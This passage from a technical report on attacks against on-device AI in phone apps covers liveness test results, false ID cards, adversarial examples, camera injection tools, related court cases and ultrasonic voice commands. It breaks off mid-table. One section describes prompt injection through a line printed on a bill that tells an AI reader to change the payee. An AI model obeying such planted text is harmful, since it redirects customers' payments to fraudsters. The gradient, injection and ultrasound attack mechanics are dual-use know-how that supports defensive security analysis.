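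An overall APCER can also hide which fakes get through. The laboratory sorted attacks into classes A, B and C. According to Facephi, a vendor that took part in the department's previous test, class A in that test meant printed photographs and images on screens, class B meant paper masks and video played on screens, and class C meant sophisticated, expensive fakes that need special equipment. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware entered one active and one passive product. The active product stopped every attack in classes A and B. The passive product stopped every attack in class C, but it was not the one passive system that reached the APCER threshold, so the attacks it missed must have been in class A or B. A buyer could be badly wrong to assume that a detector that stops an expensive mask will also stop a face shown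 on a tablet.

Results can also depend on the phone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the previous test, which involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks carried out by the laboratory. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's passive product accepted none of the attacks but missed a benchmark on one of the three phones, an iPhone 14. ID R&D also said that active systems flagged noticeably more genuine attempts by older users. The company had a commercial interest in that comparison because it sold a passive product, but an app team can easily check the claim by breaking down its own BPCER by age.

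All these figures describe the detector alone, but the US standards agency NIST applies its limit on accepted presentation attacks to the complete system, including matching.

### False documents

Many selfie checks begin with a photograph of an identity card, so an impostor with a convincing false card may not need to disguise their face. If the card shows the impostor's own photograph beside the victim's name, the selfie is genuine and the faces match. The software has to detect the forgery from the card itself, by looking for altered lettering, inconsistent data, missing security features or signs that the "card" is a picture on a screen.

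Document checks did worse than face checks in RIVR. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. Another accepted just under 5.7% of false documents, which met the threshold. A third rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of false ones, so it was more likely to accept a false document than a genuine one. By contrast, ten of the 16 systems that compared a selfie with a document photograph met the thresholds for matching.

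The card and the face therefore need separate threat records. A team that spends its budget on a better liveness check may be protecting the route that is already harder to attack.

### Patterns computed from the app's own model

A mask has to look like someone. An adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong answer, only has to push one calculation the wrong way, and a person may see nothing unusual. With *x* again standing for the model's input and *f* for the model, let *y* be the right answer and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

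max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with every value in *δ* between −*ε* and *ε*.

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough to go unnoticed. For the selfie described earlier, *δ* has 150,528 values. The gradient of the loss shows, for all of them at once, whether raising or lowering each value would make the answer worse. The attacker moves every value slightly in whichever direction makes the answer worse, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Developers train models with the same calculation, but they adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss.

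The attacker needs the model's structure and weights to calculate the gradient exactly, and anyone who installs an app with an on-device model gets both. The attacker can then work out the pattern in advance and test it on a copy of the app as often as necessary without the developer noticing. The remaining obstacle is that the usual file formats for phones contain what is needed to run a network but don't support calculating gradients.

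Researchers first got round this obstacle by crafting inputs against a similar model. Most app developers take a public model and adapt its last layers to their own task, so a similar model is often available in a form that supports gradients. An input that fools this substitute will often fool the app's model too. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found public models closely related to those in ten Android apps and attacked all ten successfully.

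Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built stand-ins closer to the app's model. They compared the app's model with public models, layer by layer, to find which one the developer had started from and how much of it the developer had retrained. They then adapted the same public model in the same way, but trained it only to distinguish the class under attack from one other class, preferably the one the app's model most often confused with it. They used this stand-in to calculate the altered pictures, which they then fed to the app's model.

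This method produced the result mentioned earlier, success against 38 of 53 Android apps. Huang and Chen selected those 53 from a collection of 63,112 apps. They found models in 394, of which 280 used only Google's standard vision models. Of the other 114, 53 contained adapted public models. The attack failed on some apps because the list of the model's possible answers was missing, and on others because there were too few pictures of a rare subject, such as prostate cancer, to train the stand-in. Developers could not rely on either obstacle as a defence.

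The figure of 38 apps also doesn't measure how often a single altered picture works. Huang and Chen tested this in the laboratory with 50 pictures for each class they attacked. Pictures made using the closest stand-in fooled a traffic sign model 78% of the time, a flower model 48% and a model of everyday objects 24%. With the unadapted public model as the stand-in, the rates were 34%, 14% and 6%. A close copy clearly helps, but a fraudster with only one attempt would often fail.

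*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a tool that removes the need for a stand-in by converting the phone's model file back into a format that supports gradients. Existing converters could convert only 16 of 244 models from Android apps, mainly because models compiled for phones contain number formats and operations that the converters couldn't translate. REOM fixed these incompatibilities and converted 92.6% of the models. In most cases, the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. Attack success rates rose from 10.23% with stand-ins to 89.03%, with changes to the picture a hundred times smaller.

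Later work widened the range of apps at risk. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe TIM (2024), which reconstructs the app's preprocessing code as well as its model. The preprocessing code matters because an attacker alters the original picture, but the model receives a cropped and scaled version. The survey also describes how Hu and colleagues attacked iPhone apps by using their Android versions as stand-ins. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to December 2025, lists the success rates of several such attacks. The rates measure different things, so the table is useful for seeing what attackers need but not for ranking the attacks.

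| What the attacker computes with | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A similar public model | Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021 | All 10 apps attacked |
| A tailored stand-in | Huang and Chen, 2022 | 38 of 53 apps attacked |
| Only the model's answers to trial inputs | GenDroid, 2023 | 99.12% success, with 77 trial inputs |
| The app's own model, with gradients restored | Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 89.03% success |
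| The app's own model and preprocessing, rebuilt | TIM, 2024 | 47% of 1,250 apps vulnerable |

GenDroid shows the risk of relying on secrecy to protect a model. Hiding or encrypting the model file makes it harder to copy, but an attacker can still feed pictures to the app and watch the results. Obfuscation, which disguises the file's structure, can also fail. Huang and colleagues note that Zhou's team proposed one such tool and later showed that it remained vulnerable.

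Little research covers defending on-device models against adversarial attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that these attacks made up about a third of the attack papers on on-device models, while none of the 44 defence papers dealt with them. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because the search covered only papers that used phrases such as "on-device inference". General defences do exist, including adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. A phone app can use a model trained this way, although the training usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal pictures.

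### From a picture file to a real scene

Huang and Chen altered digital pictures collected from the internet, so their patterns reached the model almost exactly as calculated. The printer, the air, the lens and the phone's image processing can all distort a printed pattern before it reaches the model.

Distance and resizing remove detail. If a phone crops a frame to 1,080 by 1,080 pixels and shrinks it to 224 by 224, each pixel the model receives blends about 23 camera pixels, and anything finer than that disappears. A printed pattern that is 112 model pixels wide when the phone is 30 centimetres away is only 56 wide at 60 centimetres and covers a quarter of the area. Tilting the phone stretches the pattern and moves it away from the positions the attacker calculated it for.

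Small changes of colour are just as fragile. A change of 1% of the full range is about 2.5 steps on a scale of 255. A printer may not reproduce such a small difference, and noise from the image chip or compression of the picture can erase it. Uneven light also adds larger differences. The invisible changes used in digital attacks are therefore the least likely to survive being photographed.

Attackers can allow for this by maximising the average loss over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, rather than the loss for one picture. They also give up the small limit *ε* and make large changes in one area, such as a sticker. The result works under more conditions but is much easier to see. A team judging a physical attack should therefore ask for its success rate at several distances and angles, in more than one kind of light, and with the phone and app that customers use.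 A rate measured on picture files is closer to an upper limit.

These losses add to the doubt that attacks against other people's phones are practical. Huang and colleagues' survey calls adversarial attacks "impracticable and detectable" once an app is on users' phones. This judgement deserves weight partly because the survey's first author, Yujin Huang, also led the work on *Smart App Attack*.

The survey's doubt is weaker for an app that also accepts saved pictures. Someone can send the victim an altered image, which reaches the model as a file, changed only by the messaging service's compression. The doubt also doesn't apply to a customer who wants an insurer's damage model to overestimate the dent in a car, because the customer can arrange the light, take fifty photographs and submit the one that works. Crafted patterns are attractive in such cases, where the object must be real and a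 person may later look at the picture.

### Words in the picture that a model obeys

Unlike a crafted pattern, written words don't depend on a model's arithmetic if the model can read. A multimodal model accepts pictures and text together. Software converts the user's request and the photograph into a single series of numerical units, called tokens, and the model generates its answer from the whole series. Nothing in this process reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from a sentence in the photograph.

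Suppose the bank replaces its bill reader with such a model and instructs it to extract the payee and the amount. A fraudster could print a line on the bill telling any AI system that reads it to give a different payee. If the model complies, the fraudster has used the camera to carry out prompt injection, an attack that Google's advice to app developers warns about. A bill that simply names the fraudster as payee is not prompt injection, because the model reads the false document correctly. Making the model better at ignoring instructions would not help in that case.

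The fraudster can write the instruction without a copy of the model or its gradients, and the same wording may work on several models. The instruction also avoids most of the losses that weaken crafted patterns, since a photograph clear enough for the model to read the amount due is probably clear enough for it to read the instruction. The customer can read it too, which gives some protection, but few people study the small print on a bill or notice pale grey letters at the edge of a page.

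The harm depends on what the app lets the model do. If the model can only fill in a payee, an amount and a date, the worst it can do is fill them in wrongly, and a confirmation screen gives the customer a chance to notice. An assistant that can also read messages, open links or send money might act on a planted instruction before the customer sees anything. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers counted cases where the model repeated the planted instruction, followed it or completed a harmful action.

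Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection through images many times on large models reached over a network. There is much less evidence about models that run on the phone. None of the 17 attack papers in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review tested written instructions in a picture, although the review's search terms may have missed papers that use other words for the subject. Huang and colleagues' survey also leaves it out of its attack categories, and treats generative models on phones as a direction for future research. Such models are already available, and the survey mentions two made for mobile devices, the E2B and E4B versions of Google's Gemma 4.

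A success rate measured on a model reached over the network should not go into the threat record for a model that runs on the phone. The phone's model is different and usually much smaller, so it may be worse both at reading small print and at recognising that an instruction is out of place. The first weakness would make an attack less likely to succeed and the second would make it more likely, so only a test on the actual model can show which effect is stronger.

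A model on the phone also lets a fraudster rehearse in private on an identical copy, and wording that works will keep working until the developer updates the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts, filter incoming pictures and change the model overnight, but the customer's photograph then has to leave the phone. Some apps use both, handling easy requests on the phone and sending harder ones to a server. A team with such an app needs a separate record for each route, and should check whether anything printed in the picture can influence which route the app chooses.

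## Replacing the camera's data before the model uses it

A fraudster who has a convincing video of someone else's face still has to get it into the app. If they play it on a screen in front of the phone, the camera films the screen, which blurs the video and adds the wavy bands, reflections and screen edges that liveness checks look for. Data injection avoids this by giving the app the video's own pixels, with little or no loss, as if the camera had just captured them.

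According to Carta, attackers turn to injection because the best liveness checks now easily recognise a screen shown to the camera. Many attackers don't need injection yet, though, because most passive systems in the US government's 2025 test accepted too many fakes held up to the camera. In *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a study of the tools criminals use against identity checks, the World Economic Forum expects presentation attacks to continue, with injection growing as more apps adopt active liveness checks.

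Injection is also easier to repeat than wearing a mask, which imitates only one victim and has to be worn at every attempt. Once a phone can deliver files in place of camera frames, the attacker needs only a new file for each new victim and can use the same phone against several companies' apps. Suppose the phone takes 40 hours to prepare and each attempt takes ten minutes. A single attempt then takes just over 40 hours in total, but 100 attempts take about 57 hours, or 34 minutes each. A threat record that gives the difficulty as "40 hours of skilled work" would therefore make the attack look much less attractive than it is.

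The person committing the fraud may leave the skilled work to others. Biometric Update reported in April 2026 that a criminal group was selling real-time video injection and other identity fraud tools.

### Route and content

The European specification on injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, calls the route by which false data enters the "injection attack method" and the content of that data the "injection attack instrument".

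Carta sorts the attack routes into two groups. In the first, the attacker gives the app a false camera, such as a virtual camera, an emulator or capture hardware. In the second, a real camera films normally and the attacker replaces its images afterwards, which can be done by hooking or by intercepting the images on their way to another part of the system.

The content may be a replay of stolen footage of the victim, either unaltered or edited. It may pass a passive liveness check, but it can't respond to a random challenge.

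Altered content starts from pictures of the victim and changes them. A face swap puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. If the software runs fast enough, the attacker can respond to a random challenge during the swap. A re-enactment animates a still photograph of the victim with another person's movements. CybersecAsia lists re-enactment among the uses of an injection tool for jailbroken iPhones (iPhones whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions). A morph blends two people's faces so that both may match the result.

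A fully synthetic face doesn't belong to a real person, so it won't match a victim's passport photograph. An attacker can still use it to hide their identity, match a forged document that shows the same invented face, or pass an age check.

The specification also has separate terms for defences against routes and defences against content, and an app needs both. Deepfake detection misses genuine footage of the victim, but a control that detects either the virtual camera or the repeated footage could stop the attack. If an attacker instead sends a clumsy face swap through a route the app doesn't monitor, the deepfake detector may be the only control that works. A threat record for data injection should therefore name both the route and the content, since "prepared video" covers attacks that need different controls.

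### Where each route breaks the sensor path

The routes differ in how much of the phone they leave intact, and so in where a defender can look for traces.

| Route | Stage it breaks | Traces it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual camera | The driver or operating system, where software takes the real camera's place | An unfamiliar or duplicate camera; odd replies when the app changes its settings |
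| Emulator | Every stage from the sensor to the operating system, because the whole phone is software | Implausible hardware details; motion readings that are missing or too regular |
| Capture hardware | The physical sensor, where a plugged-in device supplies prepared video | An external camera where the app expects a built-in one; unusual picture formats |
| Hooking | The handover from the operating system to the app | Root access; hooking software in the app's memory |
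| Interception | A transfer after capture, for example from the app to a server | A missing or invalid signature, if the app signs its pictures |
| Altered preprocessing | The app's own code, just before the model | Changed code and a different developer's signature on the app |

Capture hardware can leave the phone's software unmodified, so checking for root access would not detect it. But a phone app can require the built-in camera, which a website can't easily do for visitors whose computers have ordinary plug-in webcams.

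Interception matters less for an on-device model than for one on a server, because the picture doesn't cross a network before the model uses it. It becomes relevant when the app also sends the picture to a server for a second check. An attacker could then give the phone's model one face and the server's model another, unless the server can verify that both models received the same picture.

The World Economic Forum's researchers examined eight camera injection tools, which they collected from criminal forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Four used hooking, three installed a virtual camera in the operating system, and one combined a virtual environment for the app with overlays or copied video streams. Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000.

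Hooking was easier to build and usually easier to detect, since it commonly depended on a rooted or jailbroken phone. A virtual camera in the operating system was harder for an app to detect because it appeared to every app on the device as an ordinary camera. Four of the eight tools needed root access or a jailbreak. The other four were said to work without either, but some left behind recognisable files or copied app names.

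Timing was the tools' main weakness. Only three could pass on a live stream, and most lost sync when a liveness check gave random instructions. Only one split a camera feed in real time, with partial success. The researchers concluded that such tools sometimes got past checks in a web browser but generally failed against verification software built into an app, which can check the environment it runs in and issue challenges. But they did not test the tools against every commercial product, and the newest tool in the sample is now more than a year and a half old.

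They also assessed 17 face-swapping tools, this time only from the tools' websites and documentation. According to these sources, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send the result to a virtual camera or an equivalent. Only two had improved blending for poor light. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, so these counts probably overstate what the tools could do at the time. They are also little guide to what newer tools can do.

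More recent work on Android apps is less reassuring. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months attacking eight banking and financial apps and five biometric software kits, the ready-made components that many apps use for face checks. According to Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, all 13 were vulnerable to at least one bypass the pair demonstrated. This is consistent with the World Economic Forum's finding, because two specialists with eight months can do more than a $26 tool. But if a bank relies on a software kit's built-in integrity checks, those checks may stop cheap tools and still fail against a determined attacker. Laskov doesn't say how many of the bypasses used injection.

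### Altered code in a repackaged app

An attacker can also change how the app prepares the camera's pictures, rather than the pictures themselves. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this by repackaging Android apps, which means taking each app apart, adding code and rebuilding it. Among 1,046 apps from Google Play, they found 517 with models in the TensorFlow Lite format. The usual preprocessing steps were resizing the picture, rotating it by a multiple of 90 degrees and dividing its colour values by 255.

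Of these apps, 320 used ML Kit, Google's ready-made vision functions. ML Kit stores each picture with its height, width and rotation, so nearly the same change works in many apps. Sang and colleagues inserted code to alter these values in 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%).

That percentage is the share of apps into which Sang and colleagues could insert the code, but the paper demonstrates the effect on accuracy in only two. When they changed the rotation, face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working. They tested changes of size on Google's sample code and found that larger pictures slowed detection. Some of the modified apps would not install. Huang and colleagues say the attack also manipulates colour normalisation, but the experiments in the original paper changed only size and rotation.

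Changing how the app handles colour could do similar damage. If the code swapped the red and blue values, a skin-coloured pixel with the values 210, 150 and 120 would reach the model as 120, 150 and 210, a pale blue. A model trained on normal colours might give worse answers, even though the picture on the user's screen could look normal.

This attack matters more when nobody notices the failure. If a face detector finds no face, the selfie check stops and the customer complains. But a model that sorts photographs of skin into "harmless" and "see a doctor" will usually still give one of those answers when the picture is sideways or blue. A team should therefore look for this attack first in features whose users can't recognise a wrong answer.

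Sang and colleagues imagined an attacker who offers the altered app in an unofficial app store, where the victim installs it. An impostor attacking a bank from their own phone would gain little from turning a picture on its side, because they could rewrite the app to replace the whole picture or the score. In both cases, the attacker doesn't have the developer's signing key, so the rebuilt app can't carry the original signature, and app attestation can report the difference to a server.

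### Testing a camera by changing its settings

A simple way to look for a virtual camera is to check the name it reports, but this catches only careless attackers. In the data from *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025), the name was missing or disguised in 2,078 of 2,812 attack sessions (74%). Often it was just a word such as "front" or "back", as on a real phone.

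Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, instead tested how the camera behaves. During an identity check on a website, the page asks the camera to change its picture height and frame rate several times. Some requests are ordinary, such as 30 frames a second, and others are absurd, such as a picture 11 or 10,001 pixels high. For each request, the page records the requested value, the value the browser reported, the value the camera actually delivered and how long the change took.

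A physical camera generally needs a moment to reconfigure its hardware. A virtual camera only changes a software setting, so it often responds faster. It may also report a change that does not appear in the pictures. The paper, published in December 2025, illustrates the difference with two Chrome sessions on Linux, one using a physical camera and the other using OBS, a common program for recording and streaming video.

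| Height requested | Real camera: picture delivered | Real camera: time | Virtual camera: picture delivered | Virtual camera: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20 × 11 | 210 | 20 × 11 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 39 × 22 | 1.9 | 39 × 22 | 1.3 |
| 240 | 320 × 240 | 94.5 | 427 × 240 | 1.6 |
| 640 | 1138 × 640 | 91.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.6 |
| 1001 | 1780 × 1001 | 92.2 | 640 × 360 | 1.2 |
| 3001 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.7 | 640 × 360 | 1.3 |

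The paper gives no unit for the reply times, but they are probably in milliseconds. The virtual camera's times were all below 2. The real camera's times were above 90 for four of the six requests, but almost as low as the virtual camera's for the other two, so a single quick reply doesn't prove that a camera is virtual.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest that the real camera applied standard settings faster than unusual ones. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because a height of 22 took 1.9 and the much more ordinary 240 took 94.5. A likelier explanation is that the browser makes many sizes by cropping and shrinking one of the few the hardware offers. The camera would then need extra time only when the hardware had to switch sizes. Going from a height of 11 to 22, or from 1,001 to the camera's maximum of 1,080, may not have required a switch.

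The virtual camera's pictures also never got larger than 640 × 360. This limit was probably set in OBS for that session, and OBS can deliver larger pictures. An attacker who chose a different limit would remove this clue.

No single measurement separates all real cameras from all virtual ones, so the team trained models on the whole set of replies. The data came from 32,812 browser sessions, of which 30,000 were genuine and 2,812 were attacks. Some attackers injected still images or prepared videos, and others swapped faces live. The team used 60% of the sessions for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. It trained two models that combine many small decision trees, and a third that merged the two. All three performed about equally well, and the paper reports these error rates:

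| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine sessions flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even in the most lenient row, the detector flags about one honest customer in seven. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch 90 of them and flag about 1,445 of the 9,900 genuine sessions, so roughly 16 of every 17 people it flagged would be honest. The paper calls this false alarm rate low, which is hard to accept if a bank would turn those customers away, but more reasonable if they would only face an extra check.

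The strictest row is also based on very little evidence. A fifth of the attacks is about 562 sessions, and 0.1% of that is about half a session, so the test set was too small to distinguish a detector that misses one attack in a thousand from one that misses one in three hundred.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend the lenient setting as one layer among several, with a liveness check to catch attacks it misses. Suppose the liveness check accepts 5% of attacks and flags 5% of genuine attempts. If the two detectors' errors were independent, together they would accept 0.5% of attacks (0.10 × 0.05) but flag about 19% of genuine attempts (1 − 0.854 × 0.95). The errors may well be correlated, because an attacker skilled enough to disguise a virtual camera probably also has a convincing video.

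The detector may also owe part of its success to recognising computers, since response times depend partly on the operating system and browser. Phones accounted for about 90% of the genuine sessions but only 43% of the attacks, so a rule that flagged every computer would catch 57% of the attacks and flag fewer than 10% of the genuine sessions. The detector does much better than that, but the paper doesn't give error rates for each type of device, which a team with a phone app would most need. The Linux data contained 225 attacks and just nine genuine sessions.

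Such a team can't simply adopt the published figures in any case. All the sessions, including those on phones, took place in browsers, whereas a native app accesses the camera through different software and can collect different information. All the data came from one company, whose customers and attackers may not resemble another's. The researchers also used the videos and session information to decide which sessions were attacks, so they could have labelled a convincing fake as genuine. The paper reports that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but doesn't quantify the improvement.

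Attackers could also adapt by programming a virtual camera to reply more slowly and offer the same picture sizes as a real one. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues thought that attackers could manipulate the measurements, but that the effort probably exceeded the benefit. That judgement can become outdated as soon as one person does the work and sells the result.

### The Android toolkit of August 2026

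Eight months after the study, *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) described software of roughly this kind, a toolkit that researchers at the news site Cybernews had obtained. It feeds photographs, recorded video or a remotely controlled stream into an identity check as if they came from the phone's camera.

The toolkit works at the device level, outside the app under attack. ID Tech's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) explains that it can control the front and rear cameras separately. In a typical identity check, the rear camera photographs a document and the front camera then films the customer's face. The toolkit can replace the rear camera's image with a picture of a document and the front camera's video with a matching face. It can also change what the phone reports about its model, location and security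 state, so an app that checks the phone for signs of tampering may get false information.

Terekhin (2026), in *Injection Attacks Are Evolving*, adds that the toolkit imitates the movement, timing and metadata of a normal camera. Terekhin has a commercial interest in the threat as head of product at Regula, which sells identity verification. But the description matches ID Tech's, and it weakens the assumption that imitating a camera's behaviour isn't worth the effort. Nobody has published a test of the toolkit against the Verigram detector, so it isn't known whether the imitation can fool it.

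Cybernews collected working modules, scripts, device data and identity pictures, which show that the toolkit exists and what its parts are for. It found no evidence that any verification provider had accepted a false identity through the toolkit, and said that the software may not have been widely used. The phone must be unlocked, rooted and extensively modified, which puts the toolkit beyond most casual users. For a threat record, the case is good evidence of what an attacker can build, but not of how often the attack succeeds.

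### Arrests and court cases

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes the target as a company that issues digital certificates, which people in Spain can use to sign legally recognised documents. He is said to have used deepfake software, altered photographs, and special lighting to imitate the security features on forged documents. During one video check, the face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. Investigators linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices.

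No court had ruled on these accusations at the time of the report. SC Media doesn't report how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, or how the altered video reached the company. His real face appeared momentarily, which suggests that a real camera was filming him and that software altered the video before the company received it. The lighting suggests that he also held physical documents up to a camera. If so, the alleged fraud combined data injection for the face with a presentation attack for the document. The reports also don't establish that an on-device model was involved.

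A civil case in the Chinese city of Hangzhou provides firmer evidence of how false video reaches an app. Two defendants, named only as Zhang and Wang, obtained strangers' photographs, phone numbers and identity details and used AI to make videos of the faces nodding and blinking. 马, 于 and 王 (2026) report for Chinese national radio, in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, that the defendants installed a virtual camera app that replaced the phone's own camera. When the shopping platform ran a face check, it received the prepared video. The defendants sold delivery addresses and shopping basket details from the accounts, and also charged for passing identity checks for other people.

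The court found at first instance that they had violated many people's personal information rights and harmed the public interest. It ordered a public apology and damages of 5,857 yuan. *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), a late-October commentary in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), puts the number of accounts at nearly 30.

This case is therefore stronger evidence than the Spanish arrest or the toolkit, because a court accepted that injected video had passed a real company's check. But the reports don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also don't name the platform or say whether its liveness model ran on the phone or on a server. Legal Daily's commentary suggests that the check always asked for the same movements, so the case is weak evidence about checks that ask for random ones.

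An employee of a large Chinese bank told 马 and colleagues that banks also examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth. Zhang Xiaohan of Fudan University, whom they also interviewed, gave two reasons why such attacks get through. Low-end or jailbroken phones can't guarantee that nobody has tampered with the camera's data, and it is too expensive to run a server's most elaborate tests on every request. The second problem gets worse as a service grows, because the company pays to examine each legitimate login and an attacker needs to get through only once.

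A much larger case is so far only an allegation. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that police in Jiaozhou broke up a group that bought personal profiles for less than two dollars each, animated the photographs and used virtual cameras to pass the checks of social media and video apps. The group allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts. If a court confirms that figure, it will be strong evidence that injection works at large scale, but until then a threat record should give it much less weight than the nearly 30 accounts in Hangzhou.

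The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes an earlier conviction in Nanjing. A man used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform, stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years. The summary doesn't say whether he injected the video or showed it on a screen, so the case is evidence that a face swap can defeat a face check, but not evidence for either method.

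### What the growth figures count

Vendors of identity checks publish much more dramatic numbers. The World Economic Forum quotes a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024 from iProov and an 88% increase in 2025 from Jumio. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites a 165% rise in deepfake detections from the vendor Entrust. Each vendor counts what its products detected among its own customers, and the reports don't give the number of checks it carried out.

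Suppose a vendor detects 100 injection attacks in a million checks one year. The next year it detects 883, an increase of 783%, but it has won new customers and now carries out four million checks. The rate of detected attacks has therefore risen only from 1 to 2.2 per 10,000 checks. If the vendor also improved its detector, so that it now catches 80% of attacks instead of 40%, the true rate has risen from 2.5 to about 2.8 per 10,000. Almost all of the apparent increase would then come from the vendor's growth and its better detector.

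Vendors' figures can also understate the number of attacks, because a vendor can't count the ones it misses. A new route that defeats its detector would make its figures fall. Vendors may also define "deepfake" and "injection" differently. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that the vendor Persona and the University at Buffalo launched a shared vocabulary for selfie fraud only in September 2026.

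Counts are more informative than percentages, even when they are small. index.vn, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the security company Talsec had helped with about 30 virtual-camera attacks in the past year, compared with fewer than ten in 2023. That is a rise of more than 200%, but it amounts to about 20 more cases at one company, whose number of customers may also have changed.

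An app team can produce a better figure for its threat record from its own data. It needs the number of confirmed injection attempts and the total number of checks, and it should start a new series each time the detector changes. It should also have people examine a random sample of accepted sessions, because missed attacks can be found only there.

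## The microphone: hidden commands, cloned voices and replaced audio

A phone that listens for a wake word keeps its microphone on for most of the day, and anyone nearby can add to the sound it picks up. An attacker can therefore reach another person's phone more easily through the microphone than through the camera, which the owner has to open and point. Five kinds of feature are at risk.

| Feature | What the model decides | What a false input can achieve |
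|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Whether someone said "Hey Siri" or a similar phrase | The assistant opens and accepts whatever comes next |
| Voice commands | Which action the speaker wants | The phone places a call, sends a message or opens a web page |
| Speaker recognition | Whether the voice belongs to the enrolled person | An impostor passes a bank's voice check or an assistant's owner check |
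| Call screening | Whether to put an unknown caller through | A fraudulent call gets through, or a genuine one doesn't |
| Transcription | Which words someone spoke | False words enter a record, or reach an assistant that acts on it |

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes voice assistants that checked the wake word and the owner's voice on the phone, then recognised the command on a server. Many phones can now do both steps themselves. A false sound works against either arrangement because it is already in the recording when the first model receives it.

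Call screening is unusual because the sound comes over the telephone network. The caller controls all of it and can play a cloned voice into their own phone, so protecting the microphone on the receiving phone does not help. In most of the other cases, the phone's owner is the victim. The main exception is a bank's voice check, where an impostor may be using their own phone.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

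People hear sounds up to about 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations a second, and sound above that is called ultrasound. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes the four parts of a typical microphone: a transducer that turns air pressure into a voltage, an amplifier that increases the voltage, a low-pass filter that removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, and a converter that turns the result into numbers.

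The filter does remove ultrasound, but too late. The transducer and amplifier come before it, and neither is perfectly linear, so doubling the input does not exactly double the output. If *s* is the incoming sound, the voltage that reaches the filter is roughly

*A s* + *B s*²,

where *B* is much smaller than *A*. For ordinary speech, the squared term is a slight distortion that nobody notices. For strong ultrasound, it can produce speech.

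Let *m*(*t*) be a recorded command, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* and makes it louder and softer in time with the command, as an AM radio station does with its radio wave:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*ft*).

Since cos²*θ* = (1 + cos 2*θ*)/2, squaring this gives

*s*² = (1 + *m*)²/2 + (1 + *m*)²/2 × cos(4π*ft*).

The second part is centred on 2*f*, far above hearing, and the filter removes it. The filter also removes *A s*, which is centred on *f*. Apart from the factor *B*, what remains is

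(1 + 2*m* + *m*²)/2.

The constant ½ produces no sound. The middle term, *m*, is the command. The last term, *m*²/2, is distortion the attacker doesn't want.

Take a 1 kHz tone in place of speech, carried on 30 kHz. The air then contains three tones, at 29, 30 and 31 kHz, and people hear none of them. With *m* = cos(2π × 1000*t*), the remaining signal works out as

¾ + cos(2π × 1000*t*) + ¼ cos(2π × 2000*t*).

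The microphone therefore records the 1 kHz tone and an unwanted 2 kHz tone a quarter as strong. The 1 kHz tone comes from the differences between neighbouring original tones (31 − 30 and 30 − 29), and the 2 kHz tone from the difference between the outer two (31 − 29). An attacker who halves *m* halves the strength of the command and cuts the unwanted tone to a quarter of its previous strength. This makes the command cleaner but harder to recognise over background noise.

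Speech contains many frequencies, so *m*² contains double each frequency, and the sum and difference of every pair. Some of the differences are lower than the pitch of any human voice. Because *m*² is never negative, it also pushes the waveform to one side. An app can look for these traces in a recording, but usually not for the ultrasound itself, because the filter has already removed it.

### From centimetres to metres

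Zhang and colleagues tried such commands on seven speech recognition systems and 16 kinds of device, mostly in a quiet laboratory. An attempt counted only if the device recognised every word. These are some of the maximum distances:

| Device | Command, with the assistant already open | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
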